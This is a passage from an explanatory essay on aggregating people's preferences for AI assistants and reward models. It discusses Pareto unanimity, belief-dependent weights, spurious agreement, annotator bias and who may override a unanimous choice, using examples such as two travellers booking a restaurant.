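where wᵢ is person i's initial weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to o. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, the products are 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10, so their new weights are 0.82 and 0.18. Ana's favourite now scores 8.2 and beats the third restaurant's 6. If it stays dry, the weights are 0.11 and 0.89, and Ben's favourite wins with 8.9.

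The proof starts from whole policies, which specify what to do after every possible observation. Because the agent can also choose between policies at random, the earlier result about efficient lotteries applies here too: every efficient policy maximises w(Ana) · E(Ana) + w(Ben) · E(Ben) for some constant weights, where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. Ana's expectation contains her utility after rain multiplied by 0.9, and Ben's contains his multiplied by 0.2. So the restaurant booked after rain affects the total only through

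w(Ana) · 0.9 · u(Ana) + w(Ben) · 0.2 · u(Ben).

If both had given rain the same probability, it would be a common factor and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The theorem assumes that each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch and Russell hope that such agents would make shared AI systems more attractive, so that rival nations might build one together instead of racing to build their own.

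Ana's interests gain weight after rain only because Ben, in effect, bet his dinner on a dry day, though this may look like a reward for good forecasting.

### When one person is more patient

Differences in patience have a similar effect. A discount factor says how much utility one step later counts compared with utility now. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives, which could belong to one person or to two. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

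| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent starts again with equal weights tomorrow, it faces the same comparison and plays again. It never starts working and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

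To avoid this, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. On the second day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working scores 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. If Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, reaching 5.8 times its initial value after three steps and about 357 times after ten.

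Pitis proves that this is unavoidable under three main conditions. The aggregate must obey the expected-utility axioms, satisfy Pareto indifference, and be dynamically consistent, meaning that its preferences today about tomorrow's choices match its preferences tomorrow. If discount factors can differ, the weights must then depend on history. The agent can track them by storing just one extra number per objective.

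This consistency leaves Ben with almost no influence after ten steps, although he cares as much about that day's events as he did about the first day's. The first day's preferences override all later ones, and Pitis regards this as a strong reason to give up strict consistency over long periods. The suggested compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at each step. In an example where tastes gradually change, one setting lowers the plan's first-day value from 3.20 to only about 3.11 and lets the agent adapt to the new tastes after 15 steps.

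### Why the constant-weights proof still holds

Neither result conflicts with the proof that only constant weights respect unanimity for all possible utilities, because that proof concerns weights that differ between the options being compared. After rain, Ana's weight is 0.82 for all three restaurants, so the reweighting term is zero, and a fourth restaurant that both liked better than the third would outscore it. The same is true on any given day in Pitis's example. In both cases, the changing weights also come from constant initial weights that the agent applies to whole policies.

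The weights would depend on the option if the assistant gave Ana a weight of 0.82 for one restaurant and 0.11 for another, perhaps because she had predicted the first one's quality better. That would bring back the original problem.

An earlier example, in which both prompts were certain to occur, showed that varying the weights between prompts can leave everyone worse off in total. When people disagree about which prompts will occur, fixed weights can leave everyone worse off by their own estimates. Scaling each person's weight by the probability they gave to the prompt fixes this, but varying the weights for other reasons can still leave everyone worse off, as in the earlier example.

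### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

The dinner policy looks worse from the outside because it produces a total utility of 10 instead of 12, whatever the weather. If the true chance of rain is p, Ana gets 10p on average and Ben gets 10(1 − p), and these can't both be above 6. So both prefer the policy only because at least one of them is wrong about the weather. If the assistant has a good forecast that puts the chance of rain at 90%, then by that forecast the policy gives Ben 1 on average, when he could have had 6. Pitis makes this objection to a similar bargaining scheme and suggests trying to reconcile people's probabilities first.

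*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), written in 1997, gave such agreements their name. Unanimity is spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life. Others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

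He argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and a bare preference isn't one. The observer therefore has to rely on people's reasons for their preferences. When those reasons contradict each other, they support neither option, so the observer may reject the shared preference but doesn't have to.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with a duel like the one described earlier. If each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and is 85% sure he will win, both want to fight. But averaging their beliefs gives each a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2 from fighting.

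Respecting every such agreement is also incompatible with giving the aggregate a single view of the world. Suppose the aggregate has its own probability of rain, p, and gives Ana a weight of a and Ben 1 − a. The dinner policy then scores

10 · (a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p)).

With equal weights this is 5 for any p, so the third restaurant wins with 6. The aggregate can follow the travellers' agreement only if it gives Ana more weight and rain a high probability, or Ben more weight and rain a low one. When people's beliefs differ, an aggregate can satisfy Pareto for all possible policies only by using one person's beliefs and preferences alone. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces this result to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and to Mongin's work in the 1990s. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by using Ana's beliefs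 to value Ana's outcomes and Ben's beliefs to value Ben's.

Allowing vaguer beliefs helps only in some cases. Suppose Ana takes seriously any chance of rain from 50% to 90%, Ben any from 20% to 60%, and each prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good at every chance in their range. An aggregate can respect both of them because their ranges overlap. But Nakamura considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Unless they all share a *most* plausible belief, someone must get a weight of zero. If Ana finds 70% most plausible and Ben finds 69% most plausible, the aggregate must ignore one of them. This holds even though the aggregate may have vague beliefs and leave some options unranked.

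### Which agreements should count?

A natural response is to apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that, under this restriction, the aggregate's utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

The second part may be surprising, since the condition doesn't mention averaging beliefs. The main step uses an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so the aggregate must be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event a 50% chance. The averaging formula follows from this. If the aggregate averages Ana's and Ben's beliefs equally, it puts the chance of rain at 55%, and with equal weights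 on their utilities it books the third restaurant.

This condition does not cover some agreements that seem harmless. Suppose a covered terrace costs slightly more and is better for both travellers whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Ana and Ben disagree about the chance, so the condition doesn't apply, but both want the terrace and neither is betting against the other. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that covers this case. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be a single belief that would justify everyone's preference if they all held it. A 30% chance of rain would justify the terrace for both travellers. No single chance of rain would justify the dinner policy for both, since Ana needs more than 60% and Ben needs less than 40%.

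Danan and colleagues (2016) introduced another version, common-taste Pareto, which looks at tastes instead. An agreement counts if people don't disagree about how good the relevant outcomes are. This covers the terrace, because both travellers dislike getting wet, but not the dinner policy. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, explain that the aggregate is then still a weighted sum of utilities, and that every belief used in it must be an average of beliefs that individuals take seriously.

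Kurata and Nakamura also consider people who decline to judge. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in another, while the status quo gives both 0. Both take seriously any probability from 20% to 80% for each state. Ann can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because she expects 10 from the reform if her good state has an 80% chance. Bob can't say so either, because he expects 10 if the other state has an 80% chance. If the aggregate ranking had to leave out any judgment that everyone declines to make, it couldn't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, although the reform lowers total utility by 40 in both states. So unanimity can be spurious even when people have the same range of beliefs, and Kurata and Nakamura again limit the requirement to cases where tastes agree.

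When unanimity is spurious, it would often be best to leave the options unranked. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies a weak condition that allows this. If everyone prefers y to x, the aggregate must not rank x at least as high as y, but it may leave the two unranked. A reward model can't leave them unranked because it scores every reply. If x isn't ranked at least as high as y, y must have the higher score, so the weak condition becomes weak Pareto. A developer therefore has to choose another way to handle spurious unanimity, such as averaging people's beliefs.

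Even the narrower principles can require a bad choice. Suppose exactly one of three mountain huts, A, B and C, is open. Ana knows that A is closed and gives B and C a 50% chance each. Ben knows that B is closed and gives A and C a 50% chance each. Walking to C is worth 10 to each if it is open and 0 if it isn't, and staying in the valley is worth 6 to each. They agree about C's chances and have the same tastes, so all three restricted principles require staying in the valley. But if they pooled what they know, they would be sure that C is open.

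*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose. It adds that anyone who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could also have pooled their information. Ordinary averaging doesn't pool the travellers' information, since it leaves C at 50%. Multiplying their probabilities for each hut and rescaling puts C at 100%, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that geometric averaging solves a similar example with three horses. But an assistant that has spoken to both travellers could more simply tell each what the other knows.

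### Shared mistakes and adapted preferences

Restricting Pareto to shared beliefs doesn't help when everyone shares a false belief. For example, all the annotators might prefer a reply that recommends a popular but useless remedy. Mongin argues more generally that preferring something doesn't make it good for you. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better on the whole. People who want a motorway to take a certain route may not have considered the route's effect on the environment.

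He therefore distinguishes the Pareto principle from a principle about welfare, which says that if one option gives everyone more welfare than another, the observer should choose it. He takes the welfare principle much more seriously, though he doesn't think it beyond dispute. A developer could follow it by estimating how good each reply is for each person and adding up the estimates with fixed positive weights. If people rate the useless remedy 8 and an accurate reply 6, but would rate them 2 and 7 if they knew the facts, the accurate reply wins on the informed ratings under any positive weights. But somebody has to estimate those informed ratings, and if an AI judge overrates a reply for everyone, it will override a preference that was correct.

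Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. People who have never had paid leave may all prefer advice on coping with exhaustion to advice on asking for time off, because they have stopped thinking of time off as possible. They may have no false beliefs and no conflicting tastes, so their agreement would still bind under all of the restricted principles. Following it would help keep their circumstances as they are.

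One reply is to ask what people would prefer after experiencing both alternatives, or to give more weight to the values of those who have. This often seems right, but the claim that someone's preferences are adapted is easy to abuse. A person who disapproves of someone else's contentment can almost always see it as adaptation, and people can't easily prove that their preferences are their own. A developer who suspects adaptation could have the assistant mention the neglected option and let users decide.

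### Agreement among annotators and losses for others

Unanimity among annotators reflects only their own preferences, even when a reply affects other people. Suppose ten annotators each gain 1 unit of utility from a reply that helps tourists find cheap flats, while two residents who never label anything each lose 8. The annotators all prefer the reply, but it reduces total utility by 6.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* why such gaps are common. The list a developer recruits from may not match the population that matters, and people who decline to take part often differ systematically from those who agree. Collecting more labels from the same sources reduces random error but does not remove these biases. Rodemann and colleagues recommend training AI systems on explicit axioms rather than on observed behaviour,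 because people seem better at stating rational principles than at following them.

A defender of Pareto can accept all this, because the principle concerns everyone whose interests count. If the residents count, agreement among the annotators was not unanimity. This defence works, but it makes the principle harder to use, because a developer can see that all the labels agree but can rarely be sure that no one missing from the data would object. Estimating the residents' utilities and including them with a fixed weight would be more useful than waiting for unanimity.

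### Are preferences the right thing to aggregate?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for agreed standards in place of aggregated preferences, and part of their case bears directly on unanimity. They argue that current training methods confuse judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences. Every annotator may mark one reply as less harmful even if none of them would rather receive it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no settled way of trading one value against another. In that case, assigning a utility to each reply assumes a trade-off that the person never made.

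Suppose Ana and Ben both want an assistant to write a false review of their hotel to get a refund. A rule against deception would have the assistant refuse, although both users would prefer that it comply. This is partly the problem of absent stakeholders again, because the hotel's owner and future guests would object. But the rule could also apply when a lie would hurt nobody, and then it would override everyone's preference.

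The theory still requires the stakeholders to agree unanimously on the standards. A developer could accept such a standard even if it sometimes leads to a reply that everyone likes less, much as people can sensibly agree to a rule that will sometimes inconvenience all of them.

Agreement on rules can be spurious too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), one group supports an amendment and another opposes it, and each believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Both therefore support deciding it by a two-thirds majority. Stakeholders who negotiate an assistant's standards might likewise agree on a vague rule because each side expects a favourable interpretation. They could test for this by working through difficult cases before they agree.

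### Who may override a unanimous choice?

The objections to Pareto show that a shared preference can be a weak reason to think an option better, not that anyone is entitled to prevent people from choosing it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't claim that the duel should not take place.

Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that whatever citizens decide unanimously should be carried out. Voters might, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least. Their decision would be legitimate even though they do not all prefer that candidate.

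A defender of unanimity can build on this distinction. Anyone who overrides a unanimous choice needs authority over the people who made it. Knowing better isn't enough, since a doctor who is right about a treatment still can't impose it on a competent adult. A developer has less standing than a doctor in one respect, because the developer sets the reward before Ana and Ben have asked for anything, and they may never learn that the developer overrode their choice or have a chance to object.

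Scholars dispute how much of the Pareto principle this argument can support. Mongin (2008), in *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être*, criticises Wolfelsperger's attempt to base the principle's role in welfare economics on philosophical liberalism. One difficulty is that liberalism protects people's decisions about their own affairs, while annotators only report which reply they prefer. Their agreement is some evidence of what users would choose, but it is not a decision. Individual rights, which liberals also value, can conflict with unanimity, as Sen's story of the book shows. People also have no authority to give up someone else's interests, so Ana and Ben can't settle a matter that harms the hotel's owner.

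For the dinner policy, the defender's argument favours telling the travellers more instead of overriding them. The assistant can explain that their forecasts conflict and that they can't both gain on average. If they still want to let the weather decide, the assistant has a good reason to book accordingly, because the dinner is theirs and they are making an informed choice.

None of the objections justifies choosing plan X over plan Y on the original trip, because Ana and Ben know both plans, prefer Y for compatible reasons, and affect nobody else. The developer could correct their utilities if they were misinformed, or add other people to the sum if the choice affected them. Weights that depend on each traveller's knowledge of the destination do neither. A developer who used them to choose X would have to claim that Ana's expertise gives someone the authority to send both travellers on the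 trip they like less.
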